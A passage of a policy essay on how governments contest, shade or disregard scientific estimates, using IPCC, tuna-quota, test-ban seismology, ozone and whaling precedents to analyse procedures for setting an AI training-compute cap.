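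*The Politics of Approval* (Hughes, 2024) describes how a session works. The chair projects a passage onto a screen, and the scientists responsible for it sit on the podium and explain the evidence. Delegates ask questions and propose other wordings, and the scientists say whether each proposal still matches the underlying report. If an argument drags on, the chair sends the objectors and the scientists to a side meeting, either a formal "contact group" or an informal talk in the corridor. They bring a new wording back to the hall, and the passage is approved once nobody asks to speak.

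De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* reports that when no wording satisfies everyone, governments can record the disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or agree to delete the passage.

IPCC authors have a veto in practice. De Pryck writes that governments can't change a statement without the authors' consent unless they are willing to expose the IPCC to severe criticism. Authors can also threaten to resign. Some made that threat in 2014, when delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice, and the two camps reached agreement the next day.

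Delegates dislike appearing as lone objectors. At a session in Madrid in 1995, the Saudi delegation stayed away from a side meeting and then objected to the resulting text. It gave way when it faced being the only objector named in a footnote. In October 2018, Saudi Arabia held up a passage on the need for sharp cuts in fossil fuel use until the chair was about to record its objection formally.

Only about 30 of the hundred or so governments present take an active part. By Hughes's count, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59 per cent of the recorded interventions on the three main reports of 2021 and 2022. Most countries send a single delegate, who can't attend two side meetings at once.

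### Arguments over "very likely"

The IPCC attaches fixed probabilities to terms such as "very likely", so changing a word can change the stated probability. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia tried to weaken the finding that greenhouse gases from human activity had very likely caused most of the observed warming, proposing to drop "very" or change the phrase to "increasingly very likely". Dropping "very" would have lowered the stated probability from at least 90 per cent to at least 66 per cent. The published summary kept "very likely". But at that year's session on the impacts of climate change, a lead author reportedly walked out after Chinese and Saudi objections had lowered the certainty of another statement, though accounts of the incident differ.

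By 2021, the Saudi delegation was using the IPCC's scale of calibrated language to argue over wording. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on that language, describes the delegation's objections at the 2021 session on the physical science. The delegation objected to the statement that humans had "unequivocally" warmed the climate system. The co-chair and the IPCC authors replied that this was a fact. The word stayed, but the sentence was changed to refer to the "atmosphere, ocean and land". The delegation also resisted calling one cause of warming "dominant" because that word isn't on the scale.

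Germany's delegate, by contrast, asked why the authors called it "virtually certain" that land would go on warming more than the ocean surface, rather than stating it as a fact. The authors kept the qualification, saying that natural variability could hide the difference for a while.

According to the chapter, the Saudi delegation used these demands for precision to slow the session and cast doubt on statements that were hard to quantify. Delegates could do the same on an AI panel that adopted both the IPCC's scale and line-by-line approval.

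Governments have had more success in removing findings than in changing them. In 2014, the draft summary of the report on cutting emissions included figures that grouped countries by income. Rich countries liked this grouping because it showed how fast emissions were growing in middle-income countries. Several developing countries wanted to keep the older division into developed and developing countries, which put most of the responsibility on the rich. Their delegates said openly that policymakers would use the summary in the talks on a new climate agreement. A contact group met over three days without reaching a compromise, and the summary lost four figures and all the related text. The figures appeared instead in the journal *Science*, where far fewer ministers would see them.

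Delegates can also obscure a finding by adding text. At the 2022 session on cutting emissions, Saudi Arabia intervened at least seven times to insert "unabated", so that the text would cover only uncaptured emissions. Climate Home News' *Saudi Arabia dilutes fossil fuel phase out language with techno fixes* reports that the country also won repeated references to carbon capture. The summary grew from 31 pages to 53. In 2018, developing countries led by China proposed adding equity and support for poorer countries as context for a passage on international cooperation, according to the Third World Network.

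The Japan Times (2023) lists the United States, China and Saudi Arabia among the countries that significantly altered the March 2023 summary. Quartz reports that China tried to cut a sentence at that session on how far emissions must fall by 2035 to hold warming to 1.5°C, although it accepted the same figures in a chart. Quartz also reports that Norway, an oil exporter with a green reputation, weakened language on cutting emissions.

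One researcher who interviewed IPCC authors found that they may leave a contentious result out of the summary before the plenary, to keep it in the main report and avoid a dispute. Session records don't show these omissions, so the documented disputes probably understate how much governments influence the text.

Most interventions are less troubling than this suggests. De Pryck, who observed IPCC plenaries from 2014 to 2022, concludes that most comments make the summary clearer and that some provide a useful "reality check" on abstract statements. Hughes finds that most interventions only substitute words or reorder sentences.

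The authors' veto would probably stop governments from changing the numbers in an onset estimate, but not from removing them from the summary. A government that wanted a high cap could hardly make the authors change a 5 per cent risk at 10^24 FLOP to 1 per cent. It could argue, though, that a table of risks at particular caps prejudged the negotiations and belonged in the main report, much as governments argued about the figures of 2014. The likelihood range would remain, but negotiators would lose the table, which is the part of the estimate they most needed. Because an onset estimate is one finding, a single deletion would do much more damage than it would to a climate summary, which contains dozens.

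### Whether to "welcome" the report on 1.5°C

A government can also accept every sentence of a report and then dispute its standing. When countries adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, they invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Governments approved the report's summary in South Korea in October 2018. The United States had the minutes record that its approval didn't mean it endorsed all the findings.

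Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, most countries wanted the conference to "welcome" the report. The United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia would agree only to "note" it, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging a report without expressing approval. De Pryck attributes their objection to fear that other countries would use the report to call for stricter action. The conference works by consensus, so the four countries could block the wording. The final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" and invited countries to make use of it.

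The dispute didn't change any of the report's figures, and it doesn't seem to have reduced the report's influence much. Journalists, courts and voters could use the report however the conference described it, and its finding that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 became the standard for judging national targets.

An estimate for a training-compute cap has fewer ways to have influence, because it matters mainly if negotiators use it. The United States opposed the creation of the UN's scientific panel on AI, so it could say that it had never accepted the panel's reports as a basis for anything. A government in that position could easily dispute the reports' status, since it wouldn't need any experts to do so.

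### Bluefin tuna and the quota of 2008

Some governments ignore the estimate without disputing it. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets yearly catch limits for bluefin tuna, which sells for very high prices in Japan. By 2008, its own scientists were warning that the eastern stock, which breeds in the Mediterranean, could collapse. They advised a catch of 8,500 to 15,000 tonnes. In Marrakech that November, ICCAT's members set a quota of 22,000 tonnes for 2009, falling to 18,500 by 2011. An outside review commissioned by ICCAT had suggested stopping the fishery altogether, according to Tag-A-Giant (2008), a campaign for bluefin tuna.

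The size of the fishing fleets explains much of this. The conservation group WWF counted 617 purse seiners, boats that encircle whole schools of fish with a net, from eleven Mediterranean countries, including France, Italy, Spain, Libya and Turkey. Together they could catch about 54,800 tonnes a year, nearly twice the 2008 quota and more than three and a half times the scientists' upper figure. Owners had already paid for these boats, and a quota that followed the scientists' advice would have left most of them idle. ICCAT's scientists estimated that fleets had actually landed about 61,000 tonnes in 2007, so many captains were also ignoring the quota.

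Supporters and critics of the deal compared the quota with different baselines. EUbusiness (2008) called it an "immediate and significant reduction in fishing pressure", since it was 23 per cent lower than the 28,500 tonnes of 2008. IUCN (2008), a union of governments and conservation groups, pointed out that it was almost 50 per cent higher than scientists had recommended. It was 47 per cent above the top of the advised range and more than two and a half times the bottom. EUobserver's *Tuna campaigners blame EU for unsustainable quota* (2008) reports that campaigners mostly blamed the European Union, and Tag-A-Giant accuses the EU of keeping its proposal secret until the last days of the meeting. The American delegation had argued for 15,000 tonnes, but the United States fishes the smaller western stock, so a low limit in the Mediterranean would have had little effect on its own boats.

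A year later, ICCAT cut the quota for 2010 to 13,500 tonnes, within the range its scientists had given in 2008. The main change was the growing threat of a trade ban. At Marrakech, several countries, including Japan, had warned that the treaty on trade in endangered species might take over if ICCAT failed to act. In 2009, Monaco proposed a listing that would have banned international trade in the fish. The proposal failed in March 2010, but ICCAT kept the quota near 13,000 tonnes until 2014 and enforced it much more strictly.

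The stock recovered faster than most people expected, partly because several generations of young fish did unusually well. By 2020, ICCAT could set a quota of 36,000 tonnes, higher than in 2008. In 2021, the international Red List of threatened species moved the Atlantic bluefin from "endangered" to "least concern". Governments had dropped the higher quotas after a year, so the recovery doesn't show that the scientists had exaggerated the danger. It does suggest that the fishery hadn't needed better science.

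The AI companies that would be subject to a cap are in a similar position to the boat owners. They have already spent enormous sums on data centres, and a low cap would leave much of that capacity without its most profitable use. The two cases differ in how easily a mistake can be corrected. A fishing quota that is too high for one year removes some fish, and the next meeting can lower it. If an AI cap is too high for a year, someone could build a dangerous model, which would still exist after the cap was lowered.

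### The 150-kiloton limit

The closest precedent for a compute cap is probably the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974. It banned underground nuclear tests with a yield, or explosive energy, above 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Like a compute cap, it limited a measurable quantity to address a worry about weapons.

The 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty didn't come from a scientific estimate. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons, and President Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could reply, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 because the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower.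 Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think 150 won mainly because it would interfere least with American weapons. The limit took effect only in 1976, so both countries had almost two years to test larger designs first. Developers who knew a compute cap was coming would have a similar reason to train larger models before it took effect.

The argument that followed was over how to measure Soviet tests. An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, as an earthquake does, and seismologists estimate its yield from their strength, using a formula based on explosions of known size. The American formula relied mostly on tests in Nevada, where the rock deep underground is hot and absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold rock that transmits the waves well, so an explosion there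 looks much larger from a distance than an equal one in Nevada.

American scientists had known about this kind of bias since the 1960s. In 1965, the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula overestimated its yield at 300 kilotons.

To correct for the bias, an analyst subtracts a fixed amount, b, from the magnitude of a Soviet test. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the Nevada formula for large explosions, which with the correction becomes:

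log10(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × (magnitude − b) − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2. Whether they broke the treaty depended almost entirely on b.

| Correction (b) | Calculated yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|
| None | About 630 kilotons |
| 0.2, the official American value from 1977 | About 355 kilotons |
| 0.35, a low seismological estimate | About 230 kilotons |
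| 0.45, Evernden and Marsh's preferred value for Semipalatinsk | About 173 kilotons |

Seismic waves that travel along the earth's surface are barely affected by the hot rock below, so they gave Evernden and Marsh a good check on the larger correction. For 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected Nevada formula gave yields three to four times higher than the surface waves did. A correction of 0.45 made the two estimates agree for Semipalatinsk. Even then, the five largest tests averaged about 175 kilotons, which Evernden and Marsh attributed to small errors in the curves or peculiarities of the rock rather than to cheating.

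The Air Force office that monitored Soviet tests had at first made no adequate correction, and in 1976 it began to report yields well over the limit. In 1977 its scientific reviewers conceded that it needed a correction, but they recommended only about half the one the seismic data suggested. They called this conservative because it reduced the chance of missing a real violation, though it also raised the chance of reporting violations that hadn't happened. From 1981 to 1990, the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations, while Lawrence Livermore, one of its own weapons laboratories, found no evidence of cheating.

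In 1984, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that President Carter's officials had introduced the correction to Soviet yield estimates to avoid confronting Moscow, and that it made tests of around 300 kilotons count as legal. The seismological evidence supported a larger correction than the one the paper objected to.

Officials also misused the uncertainty in the measurements. They described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might actually be 300. But a 300-kiloton test had only about one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or less, and a government planning to cheat couldn't rely on those odds. In 1988, the director of the arms control agency went further,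 testifying that Soviet violations were likely on the grounds that the United States couldn't yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

In 1988, the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* gave Congress a simpler explanation, measurement error, for the Soviet tests that appeared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed it. If a country tests right at a limit, measurement error will put about half of its estimated yields above it.

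More data from inside the Soviet Union could have settled the matter sooner. In 1987, members of Congress proposed installing twelve American seismic stations there, and the Soviet government seemed willing. The White House rejected the plan while complaining that seismologists had no hard data. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the White House was using doubts about verification to avoid a complete test ban, and they quote a former Pentagon official who said much the same. Neither was a neutral witness, since van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study and Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet site. But Evernden and Marsh independently reached the same view of the yields, using methods anyone could check.

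In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each exploded a nuclear device at its own test site while the other's scientists measured the yield. The Americans preferred a method that used a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and scientists calculated the yield from how fast it shortened. At the Nevada test, this method reportedly gave 155 to 163 kilotons, which appeared to put the United States in violation of the treaty. Distant Soviet seismic instruments gave 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The State Department declared that the test had complied with the treaty.

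The Kazakh test was more useful for resolving the old dispute, because American seismologists measured its yield on site and could check their conversion against it. The US government's report on Soviet compliance dropped the word "likely" in February 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the joint experiments with bringing about ratification, although the end of the Cold War must have helped.

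Converting a capability score into training compute would raise a similar problem. The difference between the official correction and Evernden and Marsh's doubled the calculated yield. On the invented AI scale, where ten points equal a tenfold increase in compute, a difference of three points would double the estimated onset. The dispute would be just as technical, and few ministers could follow it. A panel should also be wary of "conservative" conversions, because if it builds caution into the conversion and governments then build more into the cap, nobody can tell how cautious the result is.

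Disclosures of training compute would make it possible to calibrate that conversion, as the Kazakh test did for the seismic one. Seismologists could calibrate their formula with an ordinary legal explosion, but an equally direct check on where danger begins would require building a dangerous model.

### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Its first version required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Negotiators agreed to this without waiting for scientists to establish that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole.

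Governments arranged to receive better estimates under the Montreal Protocol. The treaty requires its parties to review the controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels beforehand. One panel assesses the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss on health and nature, and a third the technology and cost of replacements. The experts finish their own reports without line-by-line approval from governments, and the parties then negotiate over what to do.

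The first assessments, in 1989, showed that halving CFC use would still let chlorine build up in the atmosphere. In 1990, the parties agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996. They could do this quickly because a decision to speed up cuts in chemicals already on the list binds every member without further ratification.

The procedure clearly helped. Delegates who disliked a finding could not bargain over its wording, and scientists could show them how much chlorine would remain under each proposed schedule. A table of risks at different caps would do much the same. The technology panel probably mattered as much as the atmospheric one, because it included engineers from the industries that used the chemicals, who could report which uses had a working replacement.

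But governments also had less reason to fight, because replacements were often cheap. Spray-can makers could switch to other propellants, and electronics companies found they could clean circuit boards with water or skip the cleaning. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and could expect to sell the substitutes.

The same treaty and system of panels also covered methyl bromide, a gas that farmers, particularly strawberry and tomato growers in the United States, used to sterilise soil. They had no replacement that was as cheap and effective. Industrial countries were supposed to phase out methyl bromide by 2005, but the United States obtained "critical use" exemptions for that year equal to more than a third of its 1991 consumption. It also argued with the experts about how much its farmers needed. By then, following the panels' advice had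 become expensive, though the panels were no less independent than before.

This is only one comparison, and farmers have political influence that makers of circuit boards lack. Still, it suggests that governments acted largely because cheap substitutes existed, and that the procedure made it easier for them to act once they were willing. In this respect, frontier AI looks more like methyl bromide than like spray cans. A company could replace some training compute with better methods or longer reasoning, but if those substitutes worked well enough that a cap caused little difficulty, the cap would also provide less protection.

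Like the ozone panels, the two existing AI panels don't need governments to approve their text. This would keep delegates from rewriting an estimate of where dangerous capabilities begin, but governments would still give up just as much by accepting a low cap.

### The same tactics against an onset estimate

Each of these tactics could appear in talks on a training-compute cap.

| Tactic | Earlier use | Possible use against an onset estimate |
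|---|---|---|
| Contest the number | China and Saudi Arabia on "very likely", 2007 | Press the panel to call an onset below 10^24 FLOP "exceptionally unlikely" instead of "very unlikely" |
| Contest the method | The half-size seismic correction, 1977 | Choose a conversion from capability to compute that favours the cap one wants |
| Contest the definition | The dispute over country groups, 2014 | Count a model as dangerous only if it can guide a novice through every step unaided |
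| Contest the report's status | "Welcome" or "note", 2018 | Call the estimate one input among many |
| Accept the estimate and disregard it | The tuna quota, 2008 | Praise the panel, then set the cap just above the largest run anyone has planned |

Outsiders can spot the last of these most easily. The tuna quota and the scientific advice were both public and in tonnes, so campaigners had compared them and told the press within two days of the decision. Outsiders could make the same comparison for a compute cap if the panel had published the risk at each level of compute.

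A dispute over method is much harder for outsiders to judge. Seismologists had published good evidence of the bias between the test sites by the early 1970s, yet the US government kept accusing the Soviet Union until the end of the 1980s. The rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same during that dispute, but the conversion from capability to compute changes every few months, so a government that lost one argument about it could soon start another.

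## When shading an estimate pays, and which procedures resist it

A government that wants a particular cap can influence the estimate behind it without lying. It can send the panel its most reassuring test results, argue for a narrower range, or nominate a scientist whose honest opinion it likes. These are all forms of shading, which means reporting, wording or selecting evidence to move an estimate towards the outcome one prefers. Shading works less well on people who know the adviser's interests, because they discount the advice. Economists have a model of how much information the advice still conveys.

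### What an interested adviser can credibly say

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied an adviser who knows something that a decision-maker doesn't, and who would prefer a somewhat different decision. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the adviser divides the possible values into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval contains the true one.

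Suppose a state with large AI companies knows exactly how much compute it takes to reach dangerous capabilities. The other parties to the treaty know only that this amount, written as a power of ten, has an exponent between 24 and 28, with every value equally likely. They want to cap compute at exactly that amount, while the state wants the cap 0.4 orders of magnitude higher, or about two and a half times as much compute. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the cap's exponent and the exponent it wanted.

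The state can't credibly give an exact figure. If the true exponent were 25.0 and the others believed whatever they heard, the state would report 25.4. Expecting this, the others would subtract 0.4, so the state would report 25.8, and the figures would keep climbing until the others could learn nothing from them.

A state can still have reason to tell the truth if its statement is vaguer. Suppose it can say only "below 10^25.2" or "above 10^25.2", and the others then set the cap in the middle of the interval it names, at 10^24.6 or 10^26.6. If the true exponent is 25.0, the state wants 25.4, which is closer to 24.6 than to 26.6, so it truthfully says "below". If the true exponent is 25.4, it wants 25.8, which is closer to 26.6, so it truthfully says "above". If the true exponent is exactly 25.2, it is indifferent between the two statements.

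If the range is L orders of magnitude wide and the state's ideal cap is b orders of magnitude above everyone else's, the state can make N distinguishable statements only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than L.

| Gap between the ideal caps (orders of magnitude) | Most statements possible | Dividing lines | Typical error in the resulting cap (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 10^24.5 and 10^25.9 | 0.5 |
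| 0.4 | 2 | 10^25.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 10^24.4 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 or more | 1 | None | 1.2 |

At a gap of one order of magnitude or more, nothing the state says is informative, and the others might as well not ask.

Negotiators should listen most closely when a government speaks against its own interest, because its statements are most precise then. The intervals are narrow at the low end and wide at the high end, so a state that wants a high cap is most informative when it admits that danger begins early. The reverse is true of a cautious state that wants the cap 0.4 lower than everyone else does. It can say only that danger begins "below" or "above" 10^26.8, and "above" is the more precise statement.

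The model assumes that the adviser knows the true value, that everyone knows the adviser's bias, that making a claim does not itself affect the adviser's payoff, and that nobody can check the claim or punish a false one later. None of this quite holds for a compute cap. States meet again and dislike being caught, which favours honesty, but they also hide their motives and know little about where dangerous capabilities begin. The model's squared losses treat a cap that is too high as no worse than one that is too low by the same amount, which few people would accept when the cap exists to prevent a catastrophe. Different losses would move the boundaries between the intervals, although Crawford and Sobel derive the intervals from more general assumptions. The model also always has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the adviser, so the table shows the best case.

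### Shading the width

A government can also argue about an estimate's spread without disputing its median. Suppose the treaty sets the cap where the risk is 5 per cent, which is 1.645 standard deviations below the median. The cap for the invented pathogen estimate depends on the standard deviation as follows.

| Standard deviation the panel adopts | Cap under the 5 per cent rule | Risk at that cap if 1.5 was correct |
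|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10^25.7 FLOP | 29% |
| 1.0 | 10^24.9 FLOP | 14% |
| 1.5 | 10^24.0 FLOP | 5% |
| 2.0 | 10^23.2 FLOP | 1% |

Cutting the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.0 raises the cap more than sixfold without changing the median. A delegation would have to move the median from 10^26.5 to 10^27.3 to get the same result, and any journalist who had seen the draft would notice.

Arguments for a narrower curve also sound harmless. A delegation might ask the panel to set aside an outlying study, or to count two surveys as independent evidence although many of the same people answered both. If each survey alone justified a curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, treating them as independent would reduce the standard deviation to 1.06 and raise the cap to about 10^24.8.

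A cautious government can do the reverse and insist on every conceivable source of doubt until the standard deviation reaches 2.0 and the cap falls to 10^23.2. Its delegates would seem humble, but the treaty would forbid models that the panel's honest estimate allows.

### Members, definitions and missing results

Appointments can shift an estimate even if every member is honest. In the hypothetical panel of forty, thirty members estimate 10^27 FLOP and ten estimate 10^25, and averaging their probabilities gives a cap of about 10^24.1 under the 5 per cent rule. If governments replaced five of the ten with people who estimate 10^27, the cap would rise to about 10^24.6, roughly three times as high.

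Some evidence suggests that experts' views on these matters vary with their employers. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. On whether compute thresholds should help identify systems for further scrutiny, respondents outside the private sector averaged 0.79 and those inside it −0.17. Company respondents also worried less about the weaknesses of current model tests, averaging 0.67 against 1.46. They may know the tests better, and only about a fifth of respondents came from the private sector. Still, the views on a panel would probably depend on which group most of its members came from.

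Choosing a convenient definition of danger is another way to shade the estimate. On the invented capability scale, ten points correspond to a tenfold increase in compute. Suppose a model that scores 182 helps a fifth of beginners complete the harmless test task, and one that scores 188 helps half of them complete it. Setting the threshold for danger at half instead of a fifth then puts the onset at about four times as much compute. Either definition is defensible, so a panel should settle on one before anyone sees the results, or publish an estimate for both.

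A company can shade the estimate by withholding evidence. Suppose one finds that a model trained with 10^25.5 FLOP already has the pathogen capability and tells nobody. If the panel knew, it would rule out any onset above that level. The chance that 10^24 FLOP is enough would rise from 5 to 19 per cent, and the cap under the 5 per cent rule would fall almost eightfold, from 10^24 to 10^23.1 FLOP. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed strongly that companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold (1.44), and even more strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54, the second-highest score in the survey).

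Withheld results are easier to deal with than biased opinions. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which an adviser can say anything from models in which the adviser has verifiable evidence, which they can hide but not fake. Test records are closer to verifiable evidence. A panel that knows a company ran a test can treat silence as bad news, which gives any company with a good result a reason to publish it. This works only if the panel knows about the test, so a rule could require developers to register dangerous-capability tests before running them, as medical researchers register clinical trials.

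### Why a median resists exaggeration

Some ways of combining opinions make exaggeration pointless. For example, if five panel members report 24, 25, 26, 26.5 and 27 as the exponent at which they think danger begins, the median is 26 and the mean is 25.7. If the last member reports 32 instead of 27, the median stays at 26 but the mean rises to 26.7.

Under the mean, the member at 27 would gain by exaggerating and could raise the panel's figure to 27 by reporting 33.5. The member at 24 could lower it to 24 by reporting 15.5, an amount of compute that a single modern chip can do in a few seconds. Neither can gain under the median. The member at 27 is already above the middle, so a higher report changes nothing, and a report below 26 could only move the result further from 27.

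Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out when this holds. Each voter must have one favourite value and like other values less the further they lie from it in either direction. The general rule, restated in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* (Laraki and Varloot, 2021), takes the median of the real votes together with "phantom" votes that the designers fix in advance. By placing phantom votes at the extremes, a cautious panel could always select, say, the second-lowest of five reports. That would be 25 here, and exaggerating would still gain a voter nothing.

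Taking the median gives members a reason to report the value they want, which may differ from the one they believe is correct. If all five members shade their reports upwards by 0.4, the median rises by 0.4.

The median is also vulnerable to coalitions, because three of the five members acting together can put it wherever they like. If all three cared only about this figure, no joint misreport would benefit every one of them. But a government could instruct members it had nominated, or trade support on another matter. Winning over the member at 26 alone would move the median to 26.5. The median also doesn't help if all five members have read the same biased evidence, since honest members would then agree on the wrong number.

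A cap also depends on probabilities in the lower tail, which a single figure from each member doesn't provide. Laraki and Varloot extend the median to whole probability curves. For each possible cap, the panel takes the median of its members' probabilities that danger begins at or below that cap. No member can bring the panel's probability closer to their own by misreporting, whichever cap negotiators later consider.

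For the panel of forty, though, this method ignores the estimates of the ten worried members. Laraki and Varloot recognise the problem and offer a "proportional" rule that resists exaggeration equally well. When members have equal weight, the rule reports the largest probability y for which at least a share y of them put the chance at y or higher. At 10^24 FLOP, the ten worried members put the chance at about 16 per cent and the other thirty put it near zero, so the rule reports about 16 per cent.

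| Way of combining the forty | Chance that 10^24 is enough | Chance that 10^25 is enough | Chance that 10^26 is enough | Cap under the 5 per cent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 4% | 14% | 33% | 10^24.1 |
| Median probability | 0.1% | 2% | 16% | 10^25.4 |
| Proportional rule | 16% | 25% | 25% | 10^23.4 |

The two rules that resist shading give caps that differ by a factor of a hundred when applied to the same forty opinions. Governments would fight over which rule to use if they already knew the opinions, so they have to choose the rule before they see them.

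The average is harder to distort here than in the example with five exponents, because nobody can report a probability below zero or above 100 per cent. It is still easier to push up than down. One relaxed member who claimed to be certain that 10^24 is enough would raise the panel's figure from 4 to almost 7 per cent, while a worried member who switched to zero would lower it by only 0.4 points. A sensible panel might publish the average because it reflects minority views, and print the other two figures beside it. If the average moved a lot between reports and the other two did not, readers would know to look for a few extreme answers.

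### Procedures that protect the members and the evidence

Experts who serve in a personal capacity, as members of the UN's scientific panel do, can refuse instructions from their governments. But they still depend on others for grants and jobs, and serving in a personal capacity does not affect who gets nominated. Limiting them to one term would at least remove one reason to please whoever nominated them.

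Collecting private judgements before discussion protects against shading as well as groupthink. The member who wanted to move the mean to exactly 27 needed to know what the other four had reported. A written first estimate also creates a record, so colleagues can ask why someone's curve later moved by an order of magnitude.

Publishing individual estimates would let outsiders check whether members' figures follow their countries' interests, but it would also let a government check whether its nominee had obeyed. Similar concerns explain why legislatures publish their members' votes while elections use secret ballots. The panel could publish each member's curve and reasoning under a code number, then release the names some years later. Readers might still guess a few of the names, since the largest powers would have only two members each.

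Scoring gives members something to lose by shading their estimates. For instance, the panel could ask each member whether a model trained with less than 10^25.5 FLOP will get half of a group of beginners through the harmless test task by the end of next year, then publish the results. Laraki and Varloot note that payments tied to outcomes can induce honest forecasts, but not when the event is far off or potentially catastrophic. A clever partisan could therefore answer the near questions honestly and shade only the tail, where scores would come far too late. The near questions still constrain the curve, because a member who expects that model to succeed can't plausibly put the onset at 10^28.

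Access to company data matters more than any of these, since good aggregation can't make up for missing evidence. The panel would need raw results, the compute used, and a list of tests that developers started and abandoned. But it shouldn't expect this access to make governments more candid. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, extended the 1982 model to a decision-maker with some independent information, and found that this can make the adviser's statements less informative.

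If the text doesn't need government approval, delegates can't bargain over a probability or delete a table. Governments can still ignore the report, so a treaty might also include a rule that automatically turns the panel's estimate into a cap.

### The whaling commission's algorithm

Whaling provides the fullest precedent for such a rule. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted to suspend commercial whaling from 1986, largely on the grounds that scientists knew too little to set safe limits. Earlier limits had relied heavily on data from whaling ships, such as how many whales a crew caught for a given effort, and scientists had come to distrust that data. The Commission asked its Scientific Committee for a better method.

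The committee spent about eight years on the Revised Management Procedure. Members tested rival procedures on simulated whale populations, with errors and surprises built in, to see which kept the whales safe. In 1991 they chose Justin Cooke's procedure as the core of the method, and it became known as the catch-limit algorithm. *Updated documentation of a Fortran 77 subroutine implementing the catch limit algorithm* (Huseby and Aldrin, 2006) sets out the full calculation.

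It needs only the history of catches and a series of population estimates from sighting surveys. A simple population model links them through three unknowns: how fast the whales reproduce, how depleted the stock is, and how far the surveys are off. If scientists knew the true values, the limit would be:

catch limit = 3 × productivity × (D − 0.54) × current population

D is the current population as a share of its size before whaling. If D is 0.54 or less, the limit is zero. For a hypothetical stock of 100,000 whales at 80 per cent of its size before whaling, with a productivity of 0.02, the limit would be 3 × 0.02 × 0.26 × 100,000, or 1,560 whales.

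Since nobody knows the true values, the program calculates how probable each possible catch limit is, given the data, and typically picks the 41st percentile. This is a quantile rule, like a cap at a 5 per cent risk. Because the percentile is below 50, greater uncertainty tends to reduce the number of whales that may be caught. The program also treats each survey's standard error as four times the stated figure. This weakens shading by width, since a country would gain less from claiming a suspiciously precise survey. A compute treaty could do something similar by setting a minimum standard deviation for its formula.

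Governments had one value to set, the long-term target for a whale stock. According to *Råd for Nordatlantisk vågehval 2026* (Biuw and Øien, 2026), a report from Norway's marine research institute, the committee offered three options: 60, 66 or 72 per cent of the number the stock's habitat can support. The scientists considered all three acceptable. The Commission chose 72, the most protective, and so decided how much risk to accept without changing the science.

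But at its 1993 meeting in Kyoto, the Commission declined to adopt the procedure, although the hundred or so scientists on the committee had backed it unanimously. The committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned. The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'* quotes him as complaining that the Commission had "treated with contempt" the committee's advice, for reasons that "were nothing to do with science". Adopting the procedure would not even have ended the moratorium. In a letter to The Independent, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader asked whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the Commission, and objected that nobody outside the committee had yet shown that its simulations were right.

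American officials meanwhile arranged an outside review, which NOAA's *Report of Independent Scientific Peer Review of the Catch Limit Algorithm* (1994) announced that January. Later that year the International Whaling Commission accepted the procedure after all. Its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) declared the main scientific work complete and barred any change to the specification without the Commission's express instruction. It also barred use of the procedure until members had agreed on everything else, including inspectors and observers. Members had good reason to want inspectors, because they had just learnt that the Soviet Union had greatly under-reported its catches, including those of blue whales.

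They never agreed. Binding whaling rules need a three-quarters majority, and in 2007 the Commission recognised that the talks had reached an impasse, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018). The IWC has never used the algorithm to set a commercial catch limit.

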